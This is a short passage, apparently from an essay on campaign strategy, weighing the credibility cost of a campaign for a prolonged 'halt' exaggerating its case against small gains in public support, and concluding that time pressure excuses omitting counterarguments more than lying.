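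If the halt has to last for years, the campaign would risk its credibility for about one point of support. The argument for an exception is stronger just before a close vote, when the full 6.3 points could matter. Even then, a lack of time is a better excuse for leaving out counterarguments than for lying.
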